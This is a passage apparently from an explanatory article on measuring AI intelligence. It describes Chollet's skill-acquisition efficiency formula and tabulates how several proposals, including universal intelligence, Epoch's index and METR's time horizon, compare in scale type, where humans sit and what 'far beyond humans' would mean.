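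Chollet's formula divides the difficulty of what a system learns to do by the sum of the information it already had and the information it received. This would give a ratio scale, on which a system that needs a tenth of the information a person needs to learn the same tasks is ten times as efficient. But like Legg and Hutter's formula, it relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Someone must also decide how much each task matters.

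### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Scale type | Where humans sit | What "far beyond humans" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Cardinal on one reference machine, not even ordinal without agreement on the machine | Unknown | A higher expected reward, but never above 1 |
| Epoch's index | Interval, if the fitted model is right | Not included | A large lead in points, with no fixed meaning outside the model |
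| METR's time horizon | Ratio for task length, ordinal at best for ability | They supply the unit | Longer tasks, all of which humans can do |
| General scales | Designed as ratio, supported as ordinal | Roughly levels 1 to 5 and above, by rarity | A level above 5, where there are few questions |
| Population-based levels | Ratio for rarity among humans, ordinal for ability | From level 0 to the level that one living person reaches | Undefined, because the formula gives infinity |
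| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Ratio in theory, but not computable | Measurable on tasks that need only basic knowledge | Learning new skills from far less information |
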